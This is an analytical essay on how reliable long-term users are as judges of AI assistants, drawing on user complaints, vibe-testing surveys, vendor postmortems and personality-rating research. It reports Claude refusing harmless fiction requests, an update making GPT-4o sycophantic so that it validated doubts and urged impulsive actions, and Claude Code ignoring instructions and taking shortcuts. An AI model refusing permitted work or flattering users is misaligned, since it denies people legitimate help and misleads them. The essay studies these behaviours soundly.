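# Long-term users as evaluators of the AI systems they work with every day

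## What long-term users report and what "AI character" means

Many people use an AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini every day for months. A long-term user is someone who has worked or talked with one AI system regularly for months or longer. These users form opinions about whether the system is honest, whether it flatters them, and whether a rival would be more pleasant to talk to. A user report is a user's own account, in words, of how a system behaves or how it compares with another. Developers, journalists and researchers draw on user reports from reviews, forum threads and surveys. Long-term users know the product well, but they may also have grown fond of it or tired of it, so it is not obvious how reliable their reports are as evidence.

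### One complaint, taken apart

*I used to love Claude*, which Andrew Grush published on the technology site Android Authority on 11 July 2026, is a fairly typical example. Grush complains that Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, has become hard to work with because it preaches, misreads his intentions and turns down harmless requests. The article mixes claims about behaviour, change, cause and feeling, which are not equally trustworthy.

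Grush asked Claude, running Sonnet 5, to help with a story in which aliens hand over lost writings that cast doubt on religious traditions. Claude refused, even after he explained that this was fiction. When he entered the same prompts in a new conversation, he got the story without objection. This is the best evidence in the piece, because he names the model, describes the request and ran it twice. It shows that Claude was inconsistent, which Grush calls the real problem, but it cannot show how often Claude refuses.

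The claim that Claude changed is weaker. Grush writes that weeks earlier Claude would add cautious notes but eventually do what he asked, and that it then seemed to push back in every other conversation. When he went looking for pushback one weekend, he found one case in about half a dozen chats. If Claude pushed back in half of all conversations, six chats would still produce one case or none about 11% of the time. The retest is therefore consistent with a fall in the rate or a first impression that was too high, and it doesn't quite rule out an unchanged rate of one half. He also finds the newer models worse, yet he puts Sonnet 4.6 among the most difficult and Opus 4.7, which has a higher version number, among the easiest.

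Grush suspects the change came about because Anthropic tightened its safety measures to placate the government, which had accused another Anthropic model, Fable 5, of being a security risk. His only evidence for this is the timing. He is, however, the only authority on his own feelings, and he says he feels less than he used to that he is talking to a collaborative partner. He still thinks Claude does the best job for his needs and grants that many people use it daily without trouble.

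Grush may only just count as a long-term user. Android Authority's *I made the move to Claude from ChatGPT, and I regret nothing* (March 2026) describes a first week with Claude. That article also seems to be his, since it carries one of his photographs, so he would have been using Claude for about four months by July. The March writer recommended Claude as thoughtful and safer in its responses, but warned that some readers might find it too cautious. The trait behind the July complaint was therefore already visible in March, when it was a selling point. Perhaps Claude or the writer changed in between.

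### Character, capability, style and experience

MacAskill and Davidson (2026), in *The importance of AI character*, define character as "a set of stable behavioural dispositions" that shapes, among other things, how an agent handles ethically significant situations. On this view, an AI that rigidly follows fixed rules has a character, so the word does not imply a human-like personality. User reports cover more than ethics, so a slightly wider definition suits them, in which character is the stable dispositions a system shows across situations, such as honesty, warmth, candour or deference. A single refusal is not a stable disposition, but a tendency to refuse when fiction touches on religion would be part of a system's character, even if the system refused only half the time.

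A model's character can change while its capability, meaning what it can do, stays about the same. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) trained three small models to adopt each of 11 personas, including a sarcastic one, a sycophantic one and a saboteur. Their scores on common tests of general ability barely changed. Asked where to buy steroids, all the retrained versions quoted in the paper declined to help, one with a joke about Schwarzenegger and another with a gentle suggestion about healthier approaches. The researchers also had each model choose between pairs of traits, drawn from a list of about 150, to rank which ones it preferred to adopt. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before the training to 0.87 afterwards, so different models had converged on much the same characters.

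Maiya and colleagues point out that an assistant's character affects how intelligent people think it is. A complaint that a system "got dumber" may really be about its manner.

Style covers surface features of the answers, such as length, layout, vocabulary and rhythm. Two of the 11 personas show how it differs from character. The poetic assistant speaks in metaphor and rhyme, while the sycophantic one always agrees and excuses the user's mistakes. Rewriting both in plain prose would remove the poetry, but the sycophantic assistant's answers would still wrongly agree with the user. The distinction is not sharp, since warmth could count as either, and Maiya and colleagues describe their training as changing manner more than content.

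Users also report their own experience, which is a fact about the user. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) discusses a philosophical dispute over whether the characters that language models simulate have minds. "Illusionists", including Jonathan Birch, hold that these characters are projections in the user's mind and have no beliefs or desires. A definition of character in terms of dispositions can leave that dispute open, because a system can tend to refuse certain requests whether or not it has a mind. Some reports, though, mix behaviour with the user's interpretation of it. When Grush writes that Claude "got very defensive", he is describing a refusal, which is behaviour, and interpreting it as defensiveness.

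Users who find one company's assistant different in character from another's may be noticing a real difference. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) compared how twelve leading models responded to over 300,000 generated scenarios that force a choice between competing values. Model families differed systematically in which values they put first.

### Model and system

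The model is the trained network. The system is what the user interacts with, which includes the model along with the company's standing instructions (the system prompt), memory, tools and settings. MacAskill and Davidson count the system prompt as part of an AI's character, along with any classifiers, which are filters that restrict the AI's output. That seems right for the user's purposes, since users don't interact with the network alone. It also means that a user's accurate description of the system can be wrong as a description of the model.

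Grush, for example, asked Fable 5 about the biology of imaginary aliens. The conversation switched to Opus 4.8, which answered a narrower question than he had asked, and he concludes that Fable is touchy about biology. But a filter outside the model can cause a switch like this. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes classifiers that block a request, after which the conversation can move to another model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, an update in August 2026 cut biology-related switches by about 85% in the company's own testing. Someone who asked Fable 5 biology questions before and after that update was therefore using two rather different systems under the same model name.

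A stronger example comes from spring 2026, when users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained for two months that its work had got worse. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) includes one theory, that people had got used to what once felt magical. After Anthropic investigated, Willison (2026), a software developer who keeps a widely read blog, wrote that the complaints had real grounds but the models were not to blame. The problems came from three faults in the software around them. One was a bug in a feature meant to clear the model's older reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. The bug repeated the clearing at every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. Users had noticed a real fault but had no means of locating it, and Anthropic's engineers needed over a week to find and confirm the root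 cause.

Smaller changes of this kind are routine. In *Goodbye Claude, Hello Pi*, Caleb (2026), a developer with more than a year of experience using Claude Code, counts 244 releases between January and 21 September 2026. More than three quarters of them changed the system prompt or the tool descriptions, so someone who has used Claude Code for a year has used a long series of slightly different systems.

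### How users test, and what it does to the verdict

"Vibe-testing" means trying a model on one's own tasks and judging it by impression. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues studied the practice in *From Feelings to Metrics* in April 2026, starting with a survey of 51 volunteers from social media. Nearly all had a technical background, 92% used AI tools daily, and 82% had vibe-tested a model. Of those who answered the question, 86% had encountered a model that felt significantly better or worse than its scores on standard tests suggested. When asked what such tests fail to measure, 61% chose fit with their own workflow and 41% chose style, tone or personality.

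Their methods were loose. About half deliberately checked a model's tone, style or personality, and 39% ran the same prompt again to see whether the answer changed. Only 10% kept a consistent set of test prompts, while 51% improvised. Grush, who repeated his alien story word for word, was more careful than most.

The researchers also collected 40 public comparisons from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites. They chose them for variety, so the collection can't show how common any pattern is. Drawing on these comparisons and the survey, they describe users as personalising both what they test and how they judge it. Users vary the kind of task, the amount of context and how much they leave vague. Their criteria include clarity, tone, reliability across repeated runs, "friction" (the system resists what the user is trying to do) and "anthropomorphism" (how human it feels). Grush's article is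 mostly about friction and reliability on questions about religion and alien biology, which another daily user might never ask.

To test whether this changes which model wins, Itzhak and colleagues invented four programmers, from a beginner to an advanced developer, and took 100 problems from a standard coding test. They presented each problem in its original wording, in a neutral paraphrase and in versions rewritten for each programmer. If only one of two answers was correct, it won. Otherwise, a language model chose the winner from the programmer's point of view. The table shows the share of comparisons that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 won against the company's older GPT-4o.

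| Programmer | Original prompt | Neutral paraphrase | Personalised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 9% | 8% | 94% |
| Intermediate | 16% | 19% | 77% |
| AI researcher | 63% | 70% | 97% |
| Advanced developer | 88% | 95% | 82% |

In the first column, only the criteria differ, yet GPT-5.1 wins 9% of the time under the beginner's criteria and 88% under the advanced developer's. In the top row, only the prompts differ, and the personal prompts raise its win rate from 9% to 94%. Correctness explains little of this, since 93% of the comparisons on original prompts were ties when the researchers counted every problem that both models solved as a tie. They noticed that GPT-5.1 often gives short answers that go straight to the solution, which a beginner would presumably dislike until the prompt asks for an explanation. A user might describe such a system as curt, even though the curtness is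 a default that one sentence of instruction removes.

The effect is not universal. Between two sizes of the Chinese model Qwen3, the beginner's preference stayed at 54% with either kind of prompt.

The right-hand column is also weaker evidence than the left. Six graduate students repeated a small sample of the judgments without knowing which model was which. On original prompts, they agreed with one another 94% of the time and with the language-model judges 89% of the time. On personalised prompts, where the answers were long and the students found the work exhausting, those figures fell to 40% and 50%, and Itzhak and colleagues treat the results as inconclusive. Of the seven criteria, anthropomorphism had the lowest agreement between judges on the original prompts, at 39%, which is hardly better than chance. This is a problem because anthropomorphism is the criterion closest to what people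 mean by an assistant's personality, although single answers to coding problems are a poor test of personality.

### A rating as a sum

Psychologists who study how people rate each other have long faced a similar problem. *Maximum likelihood estimation of a social relations structural equation model* sets out their "social relations model", in which one person's rating of another is the sum of an overall average, the rater's general tendency to rate high or low, the impression the other person makes on everyone, and a remainder unique to the pair. That remainder made up 49% of the variation in liking in the laboratory sessions behind *Explaining the longitudinal interplay of personality and social relationships*. The figure concerns people and should not be applied to chatbots, but it is a good reason to include a separate term for the pair when modeling users' ratings of AI systems.

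For a user and an AI system it helps to split the pair's share into fit and bond, and to add a term for the user's standard at the time. The result is an illustration, with no data behind it:

$$R = D + F + L + B + S + e$$

Suppose a user has spent a year with system A and a week with system B, and rates both from 0 to 10 on the same afternoon.

| Term | Meaning | A (one year) | B (one week) |
|---|---|---|---|
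| D, disposition | what the system is like for users in general | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| F, fit | how well it suits this user's tasks and tastes | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| L, leniency | how generously this user rates anything | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| B, bond | attachment to this system, or a grudge against it | +1.0 | 0.0 |
| S, current standard | negative when the user has become hard to please | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| e, noise | mood, and luck with the day's answers | −0.1 | +0.1 |
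| R, rating | the sum | 7.0 | 6.0 |

Subtract the second rating from the first, and leniency and the current standard drop out, because they are the same in both columns:

$$R_A - R_B = (D_A - D_B) + (F_A - F_B) + (B_A - B_B) + (e_A - e_B)$$

$$1.0 = -0.5 + 0.7 + 1.0 - 0.2$$

The user prefers A by a full point, although B's disposition is better by half a point. Without the bond, the user would rate them equally. Fit is a source of error if the reader of the report wants to know what a system is like, but it should count if the reader wants to know which system is better for this person. Fit can also grow with use if the system adapts to the user.

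Users can feel more attached to a new AI system than to one they have used for longer. The March article's writer preferred the new system to ChatGPT after a week. The writer had left ChatGPT partly for reasons unrelated to how it answers questions: its maker's move away from non-profit status and its partnership with the US Department of Defense.

The user's standard cancels out only if they apply the same one to both systems at the same time. When a user compares a system with its own past, as in "This isn't the Claude I used to love," leniency still cancels out but a change in the standard does not. If S falls from 0 to −1.2 over a year and nothing else changes, the rating falls by 1.2 points even though the system is the same.

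Adding more users reduces random error but doesn't remove a bias they share. Suppose individual differences in fit, bond and noise give the gap between A and B a standard deviation of 2 points, and fit favours A for some people and B for others, so that it averages to zero. The average gap then has a standard error of 0.2 points with 100 users and 0.02 with 10,000. But if all these people have spent a year with A and a week with B, and their bonds with A average 1.0, the average gap settles at −0.5 + 1.0 = +0.5. That favours the wrong system at any sample size, and a larger sample only makes the wrong answer look more precise. Fit may not average to zero either, since the people A never suited have probably left.

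Grush mentions recent Reddit threads as a sign that he is not alone. The number of threads would be strong evidence if each recorded an independent impression, but it is weaker if the posters had all come to expect more of Claude or had read each other's complaints before writing their own. A real fault would also produce similar complaints, as it did that spring, when Claude Code users agreed with one another and were right.

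## What long use reveals that short tests miss

The Claude Code users who complained in spring 2026 noticed faults that Anthropic's own tests had let through. There is an argument that this was no fluke, and that developers should expect long-term users to catch things that testers miss. It rests on three premises:

1. Some dispositions show up only in long or repeated work.
2. Daily users do far more of that work than testers do.
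3. Daily users remember how the system behaved before, so they can tell when it changes.

The simplest reason short tests miss some behaviour is that it is rare. Suppose a system invents a source in 1% of sessions. A tester who runs 20 sessions has an 18% chance of seeing this. Someone who runs five sessions every working day for six months, about 650 in all, will almost certainly see it, and on average will see it six or seven times.

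Users don't have much of an advantage in finding behaviour that is merely rare, though, because a company can run 650 sessions in an afternoon. Behaviour that depends on what has already happened in a session is harder to test for. The bug that kept clearing Claude's older reasoning appeared only after a session had sat idle for more than an hour, as can happen when a programmer goes to lunch. A test that starts a new session each time and runs straight through will never trigger it, however many times anyone repeats it.

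People who do the work also judge things that automatic tests leave out. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, asked four open-source maintainers to review 296 AI-written code changes. The maintainers would have rejected many changes that pass a standard benchmark's automatic grader. They were experts on the code rather than long-term users of the AI, so this supports only the claim that people who know the work well can find flaws that automatic tests miss.

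In each of three incidents, people who used or tried an AI system noticed a problem that formal tests had missed or understated.

### GPT-4o, April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The new version flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

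OpenAI's offline evaluations, which put fixed sets of questions to a model before release, looked good. So did the A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new version and the company looked at their ratings and usage. OpenAI also has experienced staff spend a long time talking to each new model, a practice it calls "vibe checks". Some of these testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI's release process had no sycophancy test that could have shown whether there was a problem. The company gave more weight to the users who had liked the update than to the testers' doubts, and launched it.

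OpenAI spent two days monitoring how people used the new version and what they said about it, and by Sunday 27 April it could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

In its early explanation, OpenAI said that several changes had combined badly, though each had looked beneficial alone. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy, and notes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Users' quick judgments had therefore helped cause the problem and then helped the changes pass the A/B test. Nobody could have worked this out by chatting with the model. The testers had described a problem with tone, but the deeper change was that the model agreed more readily.

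The incident supports the premise about remembering earlier behaviour better than the premise about long work. The testers had not spent months using the update, but they had experience with earlier versions and a clear idea of how OpenAI wanted its models to behave. They were also professionals, so their success is weaker evidence about ordinary long-term users. Many people in the A/B test presumably knew ChatGPT well too, and they liked the update. Perhaps that was because a thumbs-up rates one answer, and an agreeable answer is pleasant to receive, whereas sycophancy is easier to object to when it recurs across many answers.

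### Claude, August and September 2025

In early August 2025, some users began reporting that Claude's answers had got worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the first reports were hard to tell apart from the usual variation in feedback. The company began investigating in late August, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent, and eventually found three separate bugs in the infrastructure that runs the models.

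Some symptoms were unmistakable. A set of study notes on the incident, also titled *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, lists Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of English answers and syntax errors in code. Others were subtler. From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and, as InfoQ (2025) reports, 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. The routing was "sticky", meaning that once a user's request went to the wrong server, the next one was likely to go there too. One user could therefore be right that Claude had been terrible all week, and another right that it had been fine.

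Anthropic's evaluations missed all this. The company explained this partly by saying that "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted in Willison, 2025). If a test checks only whether Claude finished the task, Claude can pass despite mistakes that a person watching it work would notice.

Averages also hide a problem like this. Suppose 0.8% of requests are misrouted, and each of those is 20 percentage points more likely to fail. The overall failure rate rises by only 0.16 points, which few tests would detect. But a user stuck on the wrong server has a failure rate 20 points higher every day. That user can easily notice the fault but has little way of knowing how many other people have it.

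Users were bad at diagnosing the cause. Some accused Anthropic of deliberately serving a worse Claude to save money, as Willison noted that September. Anthropic denied it, and the causes it described included a misconfigured server and a fault in the software that prepares the model to run on Google's chips, neither of which users could have seen. But in *Model output quality* (2025), its running log of the incident, Anthropic thanked users for "detailed community reports" that had helped to isolate the bugs. Its privacy rules limit when its engineers can read conversations, especially ones that users haven't submitted as feedback, so a user who sent in a bad conversation gave the engineers evidence they might not otherwise have been able to see.

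### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Most complaints about Claude Code in 2026 were about how it worked. Nolan's *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (2026) reports that developers found Claude increasingly ignored instructions, took inappropriate shortcuts and made more mistakes on complex jobs. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the dates and effects of the three software faults behind these complaints.

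| Change | In force | What users met | What Anthropic's checks had shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort goes from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Claude Code seemed less intelligent | Slightly lower intelligence, much shorter waits |
| Older reasoning disappears at every turn after an idle hour | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool | Nothing wrong in code reviews, automated tests or staff use |
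| New instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words | 16 to 20 April | Worse code | No decline in weeks of testing; later, a 3% drop on one of a broader set of tests |

The tests showed that the change in reasoning effort caused a small loss of quality, which Anthropic thought was worth accepting for shorter waits. Users disagreed, and the company deferred to them. The users' reports were evidence of which trade-off they wanted, which tests of ability can't determine.

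Some users noticed the effect before they knew about the change. In a comment under a post by Boris Cherny (bcherny), who leads Claude Code, on the forum Hacker News, one developer wrote that they had learned of the new default only after the quality of the output "nosedived". They lost about a day of work as a result. This is one person's recollection, but it is stronger evidence than a complaint from someone who had already read that Claude was getting worse.

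The idle-session bug is a problem for the premise about quantity of use, because Anthropic's staff had plenty of experience with Claude Code and still missed it. Many of them were running a version for trying out new features rather than the public one, so much of their experience was effectively with a different system. A separate change to how the program displays reasoning also hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version.

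Users may not have been able to notice the effect of the 25-word instruction. If the 3% drop means that a success rate fell from 70% to 67%, a tester comparing two independent sets of tasks would need roughly 3,750 tasks in each to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A developer who gives Claude 20 tasks a day would see about three extra failures a week and could easily blame them on bad luck. Long-term users have no special ability to detect such small changes, but they are better placed to notice a new kind of behavior, such as an assistant forgetting why it started editing a file. The instruction may also have hurt some people's work by much more than 3%.

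Outside measurements disagreed. *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026), a commentary on the affair, reports that an independent daily benchmark still showed normal performance in early April. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, cites the head of the security firm TrustedSec, whose team measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. The benchmark and TrustedSec measured different things, and a benchmark could well miss a fault that appears only in long, interrupted sessions.

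Many users thought Anthropic had secretly changed the model or was rationing computing power. Anthropic says the model had not changed. Users were partly right about the reasoning, because the lower default did make Claude think less, but Anthropic had announced that change in a message inside the program. Anthropic says it lowered the default to shorten waits that could make the program look frozen, and that it never intentionally degrades its models. It also told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure. Outsiders can't check the motive, and the only full account of the causes comes from Anthropic itself.

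In LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026), Kris Kang of the software company JetBrains says developers are left guessing whether the fault is in their code, their prompt, the model or the tools. A few users narrowed down the cause by experiment. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, set Claude's effort level to maximum and still found its work sloppy, so the lower default level could not have been his whole problem.

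### A complaint with 6,852 session files behind it

The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, who filed it on the code-sharing site GitHub in early April 2026. Claude Code saves a record of each session on the user's own computer. Ben Vanik, who did the data analysis, had Claude go through 6,852 of these files, covering 234,760 tool calls between 30 January and 1 April. Claude also wrote the text, which is available as benvanik's *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026).

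This is still a user report, since it describes one group's experience on four of its own projects, but much of it consists of counts. Up to 12 February, Claude read 6.6 files for every edit it made, and after 8 March it read 2.0. The share of edits to files that Claude had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. Attachment and rising standards can distort a user's rating, but they do not directly affect counts taken from logs.

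However, the kind of work can affect these figures, and the baseline is small because Vanik had lost most of the January logs. The 6.2% corresponds to 72 edits, so the "good" period contains only about 1,160 edits, compared with nearly 15,000 in the later one. Claude's reads per edit also fell most steeply within the good period, from 21.8 in the last days of January to 6.3 the following week, before any of the changes that people have blamed. The ratio is a noisy measure of quality, since it fell by more than two thirds when nothing is known to have changed.

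The group also went from running one to three sessions at a time in February to running five to ten or more, across ten projects, in early March. Requests to Claude rose about 80-fold, although the report attributes part of that rise to failed attempts and corrections. This expansion may explain some of the later decline, but not the drop to 2.8 reads per edit in the week of 16 February, which happened before it.

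The count from a script that caught phrases such as "should I continue?" is also weaker evidence than it looks. The script fired 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before, but Vanik built it in response to this behaviour, so the earlier zero may only mean that the script wasn't running yet.

On the cause, the report argued that the decline matched the date when Claude Code began hiding the text of Claude's reasoning. Cherny, in his post as bcherny, replied that this affected only the display, and suggested that Claude had mistaken hidden reasoning for missing reasoning when it analysed the files. Neither explanation fits the report's figures very well. By those figures, the reasoning was already about 67% shorter by late February, when all of it was still visible, so hiding the text can't have caused the drop or created a false impression of one.

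Cherny had a better possible explanation for the February part of the complaint. On 9 February, Claude Code had started letting the model decide how long to think at each step. In April, he wrote that he had read five sessions from a different user and found that Claude had done no reasoning at the steps where it made things up, even though the user had set the effort to high. He suggested turning the feature off, but the user tried that and said the results were still poor. Anthropic's final account doesn't list this feature among its three causes, and the earliest change it does list came on 4 March, after most of the fall in reads per edit. The February part of the complaint therefore remains unexplained.

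*Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), an engineer's blog post that followed the affair for several weeks, concluded that users' causal stories "were overfit to accurate behavioral data". The stories do seem overfit, but calling the data accurate seems a little generous. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* is more careful, finding that the symptoms closely match the causes Anthropic reported but that not every claim has been verified. The logs are good evidence that Claude's behavior changed on these projects, and of roughly when. They can't show how many other users had the same problem, how much of the change came from the group's own expansion, or what Anthropic had done.

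### Complaints that nobody confirmed

These incidents are famous because the users turned out to be right. Companies write postmortems when they find a fault, but seldom when a complaint comes to nothing. *The Claude Code Nerf* counts five waves of accusations against Anthropic in eight months and says there was a real bug each time. That record is less impressive because the list was drawn up after the outcomes were known. The same article recalls Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saying in 2024 that such complaints are constant and that the models mostly do not change. Amodei has an interest in saying so, but if he is even roughly right, there are many more complaints than postmortems.

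Suppose a system has a real fault in 5 weeks out of 50. Users complain loudly in 4 of those 5 weeks, and also in 15 of the 45 weeks when nothing is wrong. They catch 80% of the faults, but only 4 of the 19 weeks with loud complaints (21%) involve a real fault. Someone who read only the postmortems would see the four successes and none of the 15 false alarms.

The three incidents don't provide the real numbers. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers have felt that a model was slightly off when it was fine, and no one knows how many faults both users and developers missed.

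Even the 2026 affair included some unconfirmed complaints. After Anthropic published its explanation on 23 April, one user wrote that Claude Code had been "barely usable" for the past couple of days, although Anthropic had fixed all three faults by 20 April. Perhaps there was a fourth fault, or the user had not updated the program. Or perhaps weeks of bad experiences and bad press had led people to see ordinary mistakes as symptoms of a fault. One Hacker News commenter attributed all such complaints to expectations that rise once a new model's novelty wears off.

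Complaints are still useful evidence, though this objection limits what a wave of them can prove. In the example, where faults were present in only 10% of weeks, a wave of complaints roughly doubles the chance that something is wrong. That justifies investigating, but not announcing that the model has got worse. Complaints with a reproducible example deserve more weight than that average suggests. Anthropic says the people who sent such examples made it possible to find and fix the 2026 faults.

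### Judging effects on oneself

Even users with experience in their own field can also be wrong about what a system does for them. The best-known evidence is a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025, reported in Becker, Rush and colleagues' *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Random assignment determined whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

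The developers predicted that AI would cut the time a task took by 24%, and afterwards estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. A task that would have taken an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it. A developer who believed in the 20% saving would have thought the same task needed about 89 minutes without AI.

The developers were long-term experts on their code, but only 44% had used Cursor before, and most had used language models for tens to hundreds of hours. The trial shows that doing task after task with the tool was not enough to correct a mistaken belief about its effect. It doesn't show that people misjudge a system they have used daily for a year.

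METR's second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, did not find a slowdown. For the ten developers who had also been in the first study, METR (2026) estimated in February that AI cut task time by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the 47 new recruits, the estimate was a 4% cut, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Both intervals include no effect, but METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger than these estimates.

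According to METR, the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI were disappearing from its experiment. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably also contributed. Some developers reported very large speedups, but METR treats such estimates with caution because of the first trial.

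The mistake in the first trial differs from any the Claude Code users made. To know how much time AI has saved, a developer must compare what happened with what would have happened without it, which they can't observe. A developer who says that Claude edited a file without reading it is reporting an event they can check in the session log. That makes "it has started editing files it hasn't read" better evidence than "it used to save me two hours a day", even when the same person makes both claims with equal confidence.

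## How familiarity changes the judgment of character

A report of a single event, such as an edit to an unread file, is fairly easy to check. A judgment of character is harder to check because it sums up hundreds of sessions in a word like "honest" or "warm". Someone who has used a system for a year has far more sessions to draw on than a newcomer. They are often fonder of it too, since people who dislike a system tend to stop using it. When people judge one another, knowledge of the person makes their judgments more accurate, while liking the person makes them less accurate.

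Knowing a system better should help a user judge it, because any one answer depends partly on luck and on the question. Over many sessions the luck averages out, and the user sees the system handle a wider range of situations. Liking the system should increase positivity bias, the tendency to rate something more favourably than its behaviour warrants. A refusal can look like care or evasiveness, and a user who likes the system has a reason to choose the kinder reading. Silver, Yu and colleagues suggest in *What are my friends really like?* that we overrate people we like partly because doing so lets us keep believing that we have good judgment.

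### Knowing and liking

Weßels-van-Zalk, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Differential associations of knowing and liking with accuracy and positivity bias*, measured both effects together. In their first study, 549 informants described the personalities of 73 people. In the second, a preregistered replication, 1,352 informants described 189 people. The informants also said how well they knew the person and how much they liked them. The researchers compared the descriptions with the person's self-ratings and, separately, with ratings by peers.

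A description has normative accuracy if it fits the average person, and distinctive accuracy if it captures how the person described differs from others. Informants who knew the person better were more accurate in both senses and showed less positivity bias, while those who liked the person more were less accurate in both senses and showed more bias. The pattern was largely the same in both studies and with both yardsticks, even though people tended to like those they knew well. Informants were not assigned to like or dislike anyone, so some of the link between liking and bias may exist because a rosy view of someone leads to liking them.

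A small model with invented numbers shows what this could mean for a long-term user. Let T be where a system really stands on a trait compared with the average system, and let V be +1 for a desirable trait and −1 for an undesirable one. The user's judgment is

$$J = aT + bV$$

where a is how closely the judgment follows the system's real traits and b is the positivity bias. Knowing raises a and lowers b, and liking does the reverse. Take a system that is warm, averagely careful, less candid than most and more flattering than most.

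| Trait | T | V | Newcomer (a = 0.3, b = 0.2) | Long-term user, fond (a = 0.5, b = 0.7) | Long-term user, not fond (a = 0.6, b = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | +1 | +1 | +0.5 | +1.2 | +0.7 |
| Careful | 0 | +1 | +0.2 | +0.7 | +0.1 |
| Candid | −1 | +1 | −0.1 | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| Flattering | +1 | −1 | +0.1 | −0.2 | +0.5 |

The fond user understands the system better than the newcomer does, but wrongly thinks it more candid and less flattering than average. The newcomer is right about both, though only narrowly. However, the fond user sees more clearly that the system is warmer than it is candid, rating the two traits 1.0 apart, compared with the newcomer's 0.6. Bias doesn't affect this gap because both traits are desirable, so b adds the same amount to each. If people judge AI systems in roughly this way, "it's warmer than it is candid" is safer to believe from a fond user than "it's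 candid". This depends on knowledge adding more accuracy than fondness takes away, which the example assumes.

### The letter of recommendation effect

Leising, Erbs and Fritz (2010) pointed out in *The letter of recommendation effect in informant ratings of personality* that most personality research lets the people being described choose their informants. Like job applicants choosing referees, they generally choose people who like them. In the first study, with a sample of 403, informants who liked a person better described them as more extraverted, agreeable, open and conscientious, and as less neurotic. The effect of liking depended on how evaluative the item was, which suggests that it biases ratings of "trustworthy" more than ratings of "talkative". Informants also described the people they liked as more similar to one another, so someone who is fond of both Claude and ChatGPT might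 understate how much they differ.

The second study addressed the objection that likeable people may really have better personalities. Leising and colleagues asked 90 informants each to name someone they did not like. Those disliked people then chose informants of their own, so the researchers could compare two descriptions of the same person. The chosen informants liked these people very much and described them very positively. Their descriptions also closely resembled how the average person in the study described themselves, so they conveyed little about what was distinctive about each person.

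Some evidence suggested that informants who liked the person less were more accurate. Informants who felt they knew the person better were more willing to say negative things, but they did not agree more with other raters. Weßels-van-Zalk and colleagues found more support for the benefit of knowing someone well. Their studies were larger and one was a replication, so the benefit is probably real, but a person's own sense of knowing someone well is weak evidence of it.

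Leising and colleagues recommend choosing informants without regard to the preferences of the person they will describe. For an AI system, the company chooses the informants when it picks customers to quote, and users select themselves by continuing to use the system. People whose employer chose the system for them come closer to meeting this recommendation. They may complain more than enthusiasts, but that doesn't make them less accurate.

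### How long it takes to learn a character

If knowledge kept improving judgment, a year's experience would make someone a much better judge than two months' would. Sullivan and Chapdelaine (2001), in *Agreement in personality trait ratings*, tested something close to this with 131 new students at an all-male residential college. They randomly assigned the students to 29 groups before the members had met. Each student rated everyone in his group in the first week, eight weeks later, and 22 weeks after the start. The table shows how far the raters agreed, measured as the share of variation in ratings that came from the person being rated.

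| Trait | First week | Week 8 | Week 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.106 | 0.315 | 0.221 |
| Emotional stability | 0.129 | 0.275 | 0.230 |
| Extroversion | 0.429 | 0.324 | 0.297 |
| Creativity | 0.085 | 0.181 | 0.108 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.073 | 0.214 | 0.227 |

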